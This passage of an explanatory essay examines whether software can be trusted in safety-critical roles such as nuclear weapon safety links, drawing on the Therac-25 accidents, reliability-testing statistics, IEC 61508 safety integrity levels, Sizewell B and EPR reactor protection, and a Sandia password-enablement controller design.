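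If one of the two subsystems that must work in an accident depends on software, and nobody can justify a failure rate for that subsystem, the safety claim has to rest on the other one. The failure probability that can be supported then rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Software that stores the opening signal could weaken the claim in a similar way. Software faults elsewhere might still turn a weapon into a dud, but the Walske limits don't cover duds.

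Epifanovskaya also wants test weapons to be nearly identical to those in the stockpile. For most flight tests, engineers remove the nuclear explosive and install sensors, which changes the weapon's wiring. They leave the sensors out of a few tests, but those tests return no data on how the warhead or bomb performed. Malicious software might detect the test wiring and stay dormant until a real mission. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 similarly checked for signs that it was running on a researcher's test machine. Epifanovskaya proposes building the sensors permanently into every weapon. This would remove one detectable difference, but a test weapon would still lack its nuclear explosive, and an attacker might find another way to recognize a test.

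## Why software does not fail like a mechanism

Epifanovskaya's four variables had too many combinations to test. A steel beam can also carry infinitely many different loads, but engineers don't have to test them all. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold any smaller load in the same place, because the stress in the steel rises smoothly with the load. No such rule connects a program's inputs. A program can give the right answer for 1,000,000 and 1,000,002 and the wrong one for 1,000,001, because one instruction can treat a single value differently from its neighbors. Because of this property, called discreteness, a passed test is much weaker evidence about a program than about a beam.

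### One bad value

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, trace one of the overdoses to a counter. While an operator prepared a treatment, the program ran the same routine several hundred times and added one to a variable on each pass. If the variable was zero, the program skipped its check of the position of the turntable, which carries the equipment that belongs between the beam and the patient.

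The variable occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, gave the "set" command just as the variable returned to zero, while the turntable was still in the position for aligning the patient. The program turned on the full beam with no target in its path. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of adding to it. The fault did not show in the program's behavior on the first 255 passes.

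Even a very small function can have too many inputs to test. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Engineers trust adders anyway, because a simple adder is a chain of 32 similar stages, each with only eight possible combinations of inputs. They can check those eight combinations and the connections between the stages, and from that reason that the adder works for every pair of numbers.

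A strong link allows a similar shortcut. Most designs lock after any wrong event, so if the device's response depends only on how far its mechanism has moved, a tester needs to try a wrong event only at each of the 24 steps instead of trying all 16.8 million patterns. A short program could copy this logic, but it would run on a processor with memory, timers and perhaps other tasks, and something stored in any of them could change the result, as the Therac-25's counter did.

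Mechanisms can also change behavior abruptly. A beam can buckle suddenly, or break under a small load that shakes it at its natural frequency. Engineers know the laws behind these exceptions, so they know where to look for them, but in a program any value could be an exception.

### What testing can establish

A program does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same state, so it has no failure rate in the way that a spring does. Leveson therefore argues that software doesn't meet the assumptions behind calculations of random failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program is either correct or incorrect against its specification. But they point out that its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, so its errors still appear at random.

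These positions are compatible if the failure rate describes the program and its surroundings together. A rate measured in one setting may then be wrong in another. That is a serious limitation for a safety device, because a crash or fire will produce inputs very different from those of normal service.

Suppose nevertheless that the tests are a fair sample of real use. The calculation that gave three million tests for a rate of one in a million then works for any failure rate *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95 percent confidence:

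*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A claim of one failure in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For a program that runs continuously, a claim of one failure in a billion hours needs three billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. If the program fails during the test, the claim needs even more testing.

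In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA made similar calculations for flight computers, with a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli note that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

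Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether developers could shorten the test by repairing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far.

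Butler and Finelli's calculations also contain an exception for programs that rarely receive an input. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail during a flight. For a program that handles only one input a month, testers could reach the same target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A software gate that has to respond once in an accident would be a program of this kind. At that rate, the three million tests for Walske's limit of one in a million per accident would take about three and a half days. Testers could also easily judge the results, because the gate should stay shut for almost every input.

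So it is easier to run many tests on software than on a strong link, which is expensive to build and may not survive a realistic test. But there is still no complete list of accidents to sample from. The processor is also a physical device, and in a fire it may stop executing the program as written. No number of tests on an undamaged processor can show what it will do then.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argue that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limit of what is possible, and that the problem is more often demonstrating the required reliability than achieving it. A program may be reliable enough to guard a weapon even if its developers have no way to show it.

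Confidence in a program grows slowly as it runs without failing. Suppose someone has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After seeing it run for a year without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another year without failing. Evidence about how the developers worked can justify more confidence, but it is hard to quantify. Littlewood later wrote, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability people can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

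IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding grade of software. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Separately written versions

Weapon designers reduce a failure rate of one in a thousand to one in a million by combining independent subsystems, whose failure rates multiply. Software engineers have tried something similar. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and a voting device accepts the answer that most versions give.

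With three versions, the system fails when at least two are wrong about the same input. If each version fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 3*p*². In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred, so nearly all the apparent safety comes from assuming independence.

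John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs. If versions with that average rate had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on no more than about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was far higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result. A likely explanation is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult, even when they work separately.

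The experiment led to a dispute about its credibility. Butler and Finelli point out that any experiment of this kind can study shared failures only in programs that fail often enough for researchers to observe some. The versions in the 1986 experiment were far less reliable than anything an engineer would put in an aircraft or a weapon, so the result doesn't prove that highly reliable programs share faults to the same degree.

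The same limit makes it impossible to prove the opposite. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, a three-version system will fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If two versions instead fail together once in 10 million hours, the system will fail about 300 times as often. Even then, engineers who tested it for 100 years would most likely see no shared failure.

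Butler and Finelli therefore have the stronger argument, since anyone who wants to multiply the failure rates has to justify doing so. Using different versions of a program may well make a system safer, but two programs that have each passed 3,000 tests aren't enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. Without a convincing reason to think the programs fail independently, their developers would have to run both through the full three million tests.

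Brewer's judgment that two weapon subsystems are independent is also subjective. But he can point to physical differences between them, such as how long each takes to operate, whereas separate versions of a program differ mainly in who wrote them.

### The same fault in two machines

The Therac-25 and the older Therac-20 ran related programs, and both could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. The Therac-20's designers had added a computer to an accelerator that could already work without one, and they kept its protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block the beam when something is wrong. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware.

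A different fault from the one in Yakima injured patients at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. After an operator entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. The program was supposed to detect any change to the prescription during that time, but it checked only during the first of several short delays. If an operator typed "x" for X-rays, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, the operator could start the beam with the turntable positioned for electrons while another part of the program still used the settings for X-rays.

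The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, in March 1986. Practice had made the operator fast at editing. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed its radiation detectors. She told it to proceed, as usual. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the center put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist then practiced with her until they could type fast enough to produce the error at will.

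Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the fault and looked for it in his Therac-20. Students trained on this machine, and whenever a new class started, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same fault as in Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

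This is unusually good evidence for keeping hardware protection outside the software, because investigators traced the same fault to a tripped breaker in the Therac-20 and to two deaths in the Therac-25. Only two types of machine were involved, but the argument doesn't depend on comparing their accident rates. The evidence does not show that hardware would have stopped every Therac-25 accident. Huffman tells nuclear safety staff that the Therac-20 had the "same defects", but Leveson and Turner document only the editing fault in it and do not say that it had the faulty counter. The Therac-20's protective circuits did not depend on the program they were protecting against, but they were not strong links, because they had to monitor the beam and respond.

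The interlocks also hid the fault for years, so the Therac-20's good safety record was little evidence that its software was safe. AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 routines in the new machine, which had fewer hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software is used and can't be carried over with the code.

A precise number can easily conceal such a problem, as it did in AECL's 1983 safety analysis. The analysis left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without justification. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had passed without a failure,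 the 3/*p* rule would support a claim of no better than one failure in 900 hours.

American regulators eventually approved corrections that included, along with software changes, a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and new interlocks on the turntable. An official at the Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be certain all the dangerous software errors were gone, but it was confident the added protections would prevent a catastrophe anyway.

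### What can be said for software

Software doesn't wear out. Springs lose their strength and seals harden, but a correct program will still be correct in 30 years, and every copy can be identical. This is an advantage over a strong link, whose makers have to worry about aging and about the workmanship of each unit. But software is pure design, so every fault in it is a design fault (Littlewood 1996, *Evaluation of software dependability*).

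A program can also behave worse over time without wearing out. Huffman describes a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in Saudi Arabia in February 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery's software kept time less accurately the longer it ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. Maintenance can also add faults, and Huffman notes that some of AECL's corrections to the Therac-25 introduced new errors.

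Mathematical proof is a better answer to the limits of testing, because a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input. But the specification can be wrong, and then a program proven to meet it can still cause an accident. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose designers told the programmers that certain signals from the landing legs would mean the craft had touched down. The legs also produced those signals when they unfolded during the descent, so the software shut off the engines, as specified, and the craft crashed.

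The Space Shuttle's flight software is the best evidence that people can write complex programs with very few errors. Leveson credits NASA's close control and careful methods, but also the small computer memories of the time, which limited the program's size. Some later government projects failed badly despite newer methods and large budgets, so the Shuttle software's quality did not come from money or technology alone.

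The Shuttle's record is still much too short to support a claim like Walske's. It flew 135 missions, and even if the software had never behaved dangerously, the 3/*p* rule would support only a claim of about one failure in 45 missions. The software was probably much better than that, but the reasons for thinking so come from how NASA developed it, and there's no accepted way to turn a good development process into a probability of one in a million.

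Like software, mechanisms have design faults. The arm/safe switch in the second Goldsboro bomb turned to "armed" when the bomb hit the ground, which nobody had designed it to do. A strong link with 250 pieces could have a similar fault, and every unit built to the same drawings would share it.

But hardware usually has fewer ways to fail than software, as Leveson and Turner point out, and this makes its failures easier to protect against. A mechanism also relies on properties of its materials that nobody had to design. The designers of a strong link can get its shape wrong, but steel melts at the same temperature even in accidents they never considered. A program has no equivalent, because everything it does in an unforeseen situation follows from instructions that somebody wrote without that situation in mind. Leveson and Turner recommend that no system depend on software alone for its safety,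 and that engineers leave the standard hardware interlocks in place when they add a computer. They don't conclude that engineers should keep software out of dangerous machines.

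## Hardwired trips and programmable safety systems in industry

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors usually have the separate protection that Leveson and Turner recommend. This protection, called a trip, is an automatic system, separate from the ordinary controls, that detects a dangerous condition and shuts the process down. Engineers built early trips from switches and relays and build many newer ones from programmable controllers, so industry has decades of experience with a change that designers of strong links have avoided.

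### From sensor to valve

The textbook chapter *Safety instrumented functions and systems* explains that a trip has a sensor, a logic solver that decides when to shut down, and a final element, often a valve, that carries out the shutdown. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed ten bar. In the relay version, current flows through a pressure switch to the coil of a relay, which is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The relay passes current to a second electromagnet, which holds open a spring-loaded valve in the feed pipe. At ten bar the pressure switch opens and cuts the current to the coil. The relay then opens, the second electromagnet loses its current, and the spring shuts the valve.

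A power cut or a broken wire has the same effect, because the valve needs current to stay open. Engineers call this fail-safe. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a design standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers the loss of electrical power, air supply or control signal, but not internal failures in the instruments, which can be dangerous. If the relay's contacts weld together or grit jams the valve, the trip won't work, and nobody will know until the next test or emergency.

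In the programmable version, a transmitter measures the pressure and sends the value to a controller. The controller's program compares it with the ten-bar limit many times a second and keeps the valve's current on while the pressure is below the limit. One controller can do this for hundreds of measurements, and an engineer can change a limit by typing in a new one. But a processor that freezes with its output on will hold the valve open. Designers therefore add a watchdog that cuts the current if the program stops, and they often use several processors that vote on the output.

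A strong link is already shut, but the valve in either kind of trip may stand open for years and then has to close at the right moment. The trip is an active protection by Brewer's definition, even though a spring closes the valve. A trip also works only if its designers knew what to measure. A pressure trip, for example, does not respond to a dangerous reaction that starts at normal pressure.

### Safety integrity levels

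IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants such as refineries, grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives the four levels as follows:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
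| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. The middle column is for functions that face a demand no more than once a year, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The last column is for functions that act more often or continuously.

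Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the trip to the risk they will accept. Suppose that without the trip, pressure would burst the vessel once in ten years, and the company will accept one burst in 20,000 years. The trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. That is a probability of 0.0005, which falls in SIL 3.

If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that fails to open once in 100 demands, the trip only has to reduce the risk by the remaining factor of 20. Its permitted failure probability rises to 0.05, so SIL 1 is enough. This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that the relief valve and the trip fail independently. A sticky deposit that blocks the relief valve may also plug the narrow pipe to the pressure sensor. If this happens in one of every ten relief valve failures, the vessel will burst about once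 in 7,000 years, even though each device still meets its own target.

Engineers then check the hardware against the target. If a part fails dangerously at a rate λ, and technicians find such failures only by testing it at intervals of *T*, each failure puts the part out of action for about *T*/2 on average. Its average probability of failure on demand is therefore about λ*T*/2. With yearly tests, a valve that sticks once in 50 years contributes 0.01, a sensor that fails once in 200 years 0.0025, and a logic solver that fails once in 1,000 years 0.0005. The total of 0.013 is well within SIL 1.

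In this example, the logic solver accounts for only 4 percent of the total. Replacing its relays with a computer would hardly change the result, because the calculation includes breakdowns but not mistakes in the program.

The levels also show how demanding Walske's limits are. The target for a weapon's safety subsystem, one failure in a thousand, is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The limit for a whole weapon in an accident is one in a million, and even the best SIL 4 function may fail ten times as often as that.

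### Probabilities for hardware, methods for software

The probabilities in the table apply to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains in its account of IEC 61508. They don't apply to systematic faults, which are introduced in specification or design and appear whenever the triggering condition occurs. For systematic faults, the standard prescribes methods of specification, design and verification that become stricter at each higher level. ABB, which also sells safety equipment, therefore checks the methods used to develop a device separately from its failure probability and redundancy.

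A relay's SIL 3 rating thus rests on a calculation from failure rates, while a program's means that its developers used methods that a committee of experts considered suitable for SIL 3. These methods are probably good, but, as with the Space Shuttle's software, they do not translate into a failure rate.

Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) made a similar criticism in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* while IEC 61508 was still a draft. They wrote for a study group that advised the British government on nuclear safety. The group reviewed 24 standards and concluded that compliance alone could not show that a system was fit for its purpose. It also wanted more evidence that the usual software engineering techniques work.

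The standards are nevertheless right to pay so much attention to specification. In its booklet *Out of Control*, the Health and Safety Executive classified 34 incidents involving control systems by the stage at which the main cause arose. Inadequate specification accounted for 44 percent, changes after the system entered service for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a calculation of random breakdowns would have missed most of these causes.

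Hardwired equipment has the same weakness. Littlewood and colleagues cite an estimate that a domestic fuse fails less than once in a million years, while people fit the wrong fuse or replace one with copper wire about once in a thousand years, so a more reliable fuse would hardly improve safety.

IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, barely covers artificial intelligence. Its 2010 edition lists AI as a technique for correcting faults while a system is running, and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use the technique if they justify it to the assessor. The entry doesn't cover neural networks that perform the safety function itself. In 1998, the British study group advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behavior can be unpredictable and people cannot readily validate their recommendations. It added that if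 a system keeps learning, good past behavior doesn't guarantee good behavior later.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

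A three-part successor, TS 22440, has the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body, but its first part will contain requirements. The committee registered that part as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when a round of voting closed on April 11, 2026.

### What programmable systems do better

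A programmable trip can check its own memory, processor and inputs every few seconds and shut the process down if something is wrong. In a relay trip, a welded contact may go unnoticed for a year. Manual testing is slow and has its own risks. Control Global's *Exploit inherent safety first* points out that staff must test every sensor, relay and valve in a trip, and that a power station cannot close its main steam valves while it is running. Staff have to wait for a refueling shutdown or test the trip in overlapping sections.

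The best evidence for self-testing comes from Canada's CANDU reactors, which began using computers for trip decisions in the early 1980s. Littlewood and colleagues report that in 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure was in the safe direction. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four could have prevented a necessary trip. The operators attributed no false trips to the computers, even though failures in the safe direction can shut a reactor down needlessly.

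False trips are a safety problem as well as an expense, since each one puts the plant through a sudden shutdown. This makes the CANDU record doubly encouraging. But the record mainly shows that computers are good at detecting their own breakdowns. A self-test compares the machine with its design, so it won't detect a trip limit that the designers got wrong.

Computers can also respond to conditions that a simple switch cannot recognize. For example, how close the water in a reactor is to boiling depends on both its pressure and its temperature. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators in many control rooms worked out this margin by hand from tables. A computer can calculate it continuously and trip the reactor when the margin becomes too small, even if no single measurement looks alarming. A hardwired system that did the same would lose much of the simplicity that makes hardwired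 systems attractive.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computer-based primary protection system and a hardwired secondary one. Each has four channels and acts when two of them agree. Operators cannot override the systems' shutdown actions for the first 30 minutes after a dangerous fault appears.

The safety case required the main, computer-based system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands and the simpler, hardwired backup no more than once in 10,000.

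The designers intended the computer-based system to protect against all faults and the other system to protect against "the less unlikely faults", according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. For a fairly common fault, the chance of both systems failing would be one in ten million if they failed independently. Only the computer-based system protects against rare faults, but one failure in a thousand can be acceptable because the faults themselves are so unlikely. Weapon designers can't use that argument for accidents, because Walske's limit applies once the accident has already happened.

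As with nuclear weapons, the final numbers depended on judgments about shared causes of failure. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that the common-cause failure rates assessors assigned to the systems, rather than random failure rates, limited the claims. Littlewood and colleagues support the British practice of never claiming better than one failure in 100,000 demands for a system whose channels all run the same software. They add that complex or novel systems may need a weaker claim.

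Testing could at least show whether the computer met its target. The study group calculated that about 4,600 tests without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence. Each test took about five minutes on Sizewell's equipment, so the series would take 16 days. Testing for a rate of one in 10,000 would take 160 days, and for one in 100,000, more than four years. The testers also had an advantage over weapon designers, because engineers understand the possible demands on a reactor protection system and how often each occurs. The testers still had to simulate those demands accurately and judge every result correctly.

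The government said in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use without an acceptable safety case, as Hansard's *Sizewell B* records. The inspectorate didn't believe any analysis could predict the software's failure rate, so it expected several separate lines of evidence, including the quality of the development work and an independent examination of the finished product. The study group found the process very expensive for a "rather modest" level of reliability. Some of the difficulty was avoidable, because the designers had made the software harder to analyze by making it highly configurable for use in future plants.

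The group was generally optimistic about computers in safety roles, but it considered claims of extremely high reliability from two supposedly independent programs "not believable". It also thought some plants might need a very simple backup, possibly hardwired, because only an extremely simple system could plausibly be free of some design faults.

### The EPR and common-cause failure

The designers of the EPR, a later Franco-German reactor, used two computer platforms. Teleperm XS was developed specifically for nuclear protection. According to ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, SPPA T2000 was a conventional industrial system that ran the reactor in normal conditions but also performed some protection functions. In October 2009 ASN told the operator, EDF, that it could not confirm the safety of SPPA T2000.

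The following month the British, French and Finnish regulators objected publicly in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the normal controls were too closely connected with the safety systems. Energy Daily quotes the regulators as saying that if a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, "they should not fail together". Areva, the manufacturer, replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. This missed the point, because the regulators did not need to find a particular fault to reject an argument that depended on independence.

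Britain's regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also wanted a backup without software. In its 2009 letter, ONR noted that the EPR in Finland already had a hardware backup, and took this as a sign that such systems were "reasonably practicable and necessary". "Reasonably practicable" is a legal test in Britain, where operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The British version of the EPR gained a non-computerized safety system, and EDF Energy's safety report, the *PCSR*, describes a separate platform for it. ASN later lifted its reservations about the French plant.

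ONR reached a similar view of the UK HPR1000, a newer Chinese design, and accepted that the reactor's hardware-based secondary protection was adequately different from the other layers. The company proposing the reactor had found "significant shortfalls" in how well its programmable platform met the standard for the highest safety class, and had planned work to correct them. Because the reactor has a hardware backup, the safety argument does not depend entirely on that work.

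American policy addresses the same concern but allows more remedies. Since 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has asked applicants to assume that a common fault disables a digital safety system during each kind of accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault would prevent a necessary function, they must provide another way to perform it that the same fault is unlikely to affect. The backup can be another digital system if it is different enough. In 2023 the Commission began letting applicants use risk analysis to justify other measures, but it kept the requirement for independent manual controls in the control room.

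The 1993 approach assumes that the software fails and examines the consequences. It applies Huffman's advice to nuclear weapon staff in a regulatory setting. It requires a judgment about whether two systems share a fault, but not an estimate of how often either one fails.

### The 2017 attack

In 2017 intruders entered the computer network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used malware, which researchers named Triton, to try to alter the program in the plant's safety controllers. The controllers' redundant processors detected a mismatch and shut down the process, so staff discovered the attack before anyone was hurt.

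The shutdown shows the value of self-checking, but the intruders had already reached equipment meant only to prevent disasters. With better code, they might have disabled the trip while it still appeared healthy. The controllers also had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed it. A relay trip has no program to replace, so an attacker would have to reach its cabinet and change the wiring. This prevents one message from altering many trips at once, though it does not secure relays against a person in the building.

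### Sandia's gas furnace

A gas furnace can explode if gas flows without a flame and then ignites. One traditional protection is a valve that a thermocouple holds open. The thermocouple sits in the small pilot flame and turns its heat into a voltage, about 30 millivolts in an example from OpenTextBC's *Competency B1*, a trade textbook. When the flame goes out, the voltage fades and the valve closes. The device has no program or power supply, and the flame provides the energy that holds the valve open.

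According to ACHR News' *Furnace controller phobia*, an electronic controller closes the gas valve if the burners don't light within a few seconds, and leaves a blower running to clear the unburned gas. Most controllers try again two or three times and then lock the system out. An electronic controller handles more situations than the thermocouple does, but the protection depends on the controller working correctly.

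In *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems*, the Sandia engineers Covan and Cooper (1998) contrast conventional furnace controls with an approach based on the three principles behind the strong link. The valve in many modern furnaces opens whenever it receives 24 volts. The controller may check everything before supplying that voltage, but a short circuit around the controller can still open the valve, just as stray current could turn the motor of a 1950s arming switch.

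Incompatibility would require a valve that opens not on plain voltage but only on a pattern that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Isolation would keep other sources of energy away from the parts that move the valve. For inoperability, the gas line could have a part that melts in a fire and closes the line permanently before the heat damages anything else. A reviewer could then argue that the valve will stay shut without first checking the controller's program.

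None of this would help if the flame went out while the valve was properly open. A strong link can stay shut for decades and needs to open only once, but a furnace valve opens every cold day and may stay open for hours, during which something has to respond if the flame goes out. Most industrial processes have the same problem because dangerous materials flow through them in normal operation, so they still need a trip even if Sandia's principles can prevent an unintended start.

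## A gate that assumes its software has failed

A conventional furnace controller can open the gas valve even if a fault makes its program skip the safety checks. McGovney and Jensen, in *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems* (2016), describe a controller that cannot produce the right output until someone enters a password, because the password supplies information that the controller lacks. They calculate what happens when the software fails with a probability of 1.

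McGovney and Jensen work at Sandia, and their design is for military equipment that controls access to classified data and to other devices. Their paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons or unique signals, but the design is probably the closest public software counterpart to a unique signal.

### Access control and enablement

In slides with the same title, McGovney (2016) distinguishes access control from enablement. With access control, the program already contains everything it needs to perform the operation, and the password only determines whether it does so. An internal fault can make the program skip the password check and run the instructions that drive the output. With enablement, the password carries information that those instructions need, so a program that skips the check still can't produce the right output.

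McGovney and Jensen's program therefore doesn't specify which output wires to drive or in what order. It contains only a list of scrambled values, which it unscrambles with the password and writes, one after another, to a register whose bits control the wires.

Two processors, called alpha and beta, do this at the same time. A hardware comparator changes the external outputs only if both processors have written the same bits. Engineers already used such pairs in cryptographic equipment to catch a breakdown in one processor. McGovney and Jensen give the two processors different data, so that if both make the same mistake, as the two Ariane 5 computers did, their outputs should differ.

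### The password "Laconic"

In their example, the system has 16 output wires and must turn on only output 0. The correct register value is 0x0001. The "0x" marks a number in base 16, where each digit represents four bits, so in binary this value is fifteen 0s followed by a 1.

The scrambling uses two standard operations, a hash function and XOR (written ⊕). A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a small change in the text gives a completely different number. McGovney and Jensen use a common hash function, SHA-256. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original.

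The engineers choose the password "Laconic" and add a different ending for each processor. They hash both texts, take the first 16 bits of each hash and XOR them with 0x0001:

| Processor | Text | Start of hash | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Laconic-alpha | 0x72FF | 0x72FE |
| Beta | Laconic-beta | 0xF771 | 0xF770 |

McGovney and Jensen call the stored values "covered". Each processor keeps its own covered value and its own ending, but not the password.

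When an operator enters "Laconic", each processor checks the password, adds its ending, computes the hash and applies XOR to its covered value:

0x72FF ⊕ 0x72FE = 0x0001

0xF771 ⊕ 0xF770 = 0x0001

The comparator receives 0x0001 from both and turns on output 0.

### Starting without the password

Suppose a fault starts the output routine when nobody has entered a password. If the routine skips the unscrambling, alpha writes 0x72FE and beta writes 0xF770. These values differ in seven of their 16 bits, so a working comparator will always block them. Both values are fixed, so the result doesn't depend on chance, and engineers can confirm that the values differ before installing them.

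If the routine unscrambles the values with a wrong password, the outputs can match by chance. Let *a* and *b* be the first 16 bits of the two hashes. The outputs match only if *a* ⊕ 0x72FE = *b* ⊕ 0xF770, which is the same as *a* ⊕ *b* = 0x858E. With a good hash function, a wrong password is about equally likely to give any of the 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible values of *a* ⊕ *b*, so the chance of a match is about one in 65,536. McGovney and Jensen compare this to tossing 16 heads in a row. They apply the same probability when the processors write the covered values, which is more cautious than necessary.

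The design also handles some mistakes that both processors make. If a defect makes the hash routine return the same number in both, *a* ⊕ *b* in the equation is zero and the outputs cannot match. Two ordinary copies of a program with the same defect would produce identical wrong answers.

A match can also be harmless. If both processors write 0x0000, the comparator will accept it, but output 0 will stay off. If the equipment at the other end responds only to 0x0001, the chance that a wrong password produces this value in both processors is one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. But if only output 0 is connected, any matching odd value will turn it on, and the chance is one in 131,072.

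### Why 30 bits are not one in a billion

Each extra bit halves the chance of an accidental match. A 20-bit register gives a chance of one in 1,048,576, and a 30-bit register gives one in 1.07 billion. These odds are very close to Walske's two limits, and the extra bits would be easy to add. But the odds of an accidental match don't show that a weapon with such a register would meet the limits.

The calculation covers only the chance of generating the right information, but Walske's limits apply to every way a malfunction could cause a detonation. Cooper divides failures of a weapon's safety subsystem into three kinds: an accident generates the right information, current bypasses the switch, or mechanical damage bypasses it. If these have independent probabilities *I*, *E* and *M*, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *I*)(1 − *E*)(1 − *M*), which is close to their sum when all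 three are small. If a crash has one chance in 10,000 of sending current around the comparator to the output wire, the total is about one in 10,000, whether the register has 30 bits or 300.

The calculation also applies to a single attempt, while the limits apply to a whole accident or a weapon's whole lifetime.

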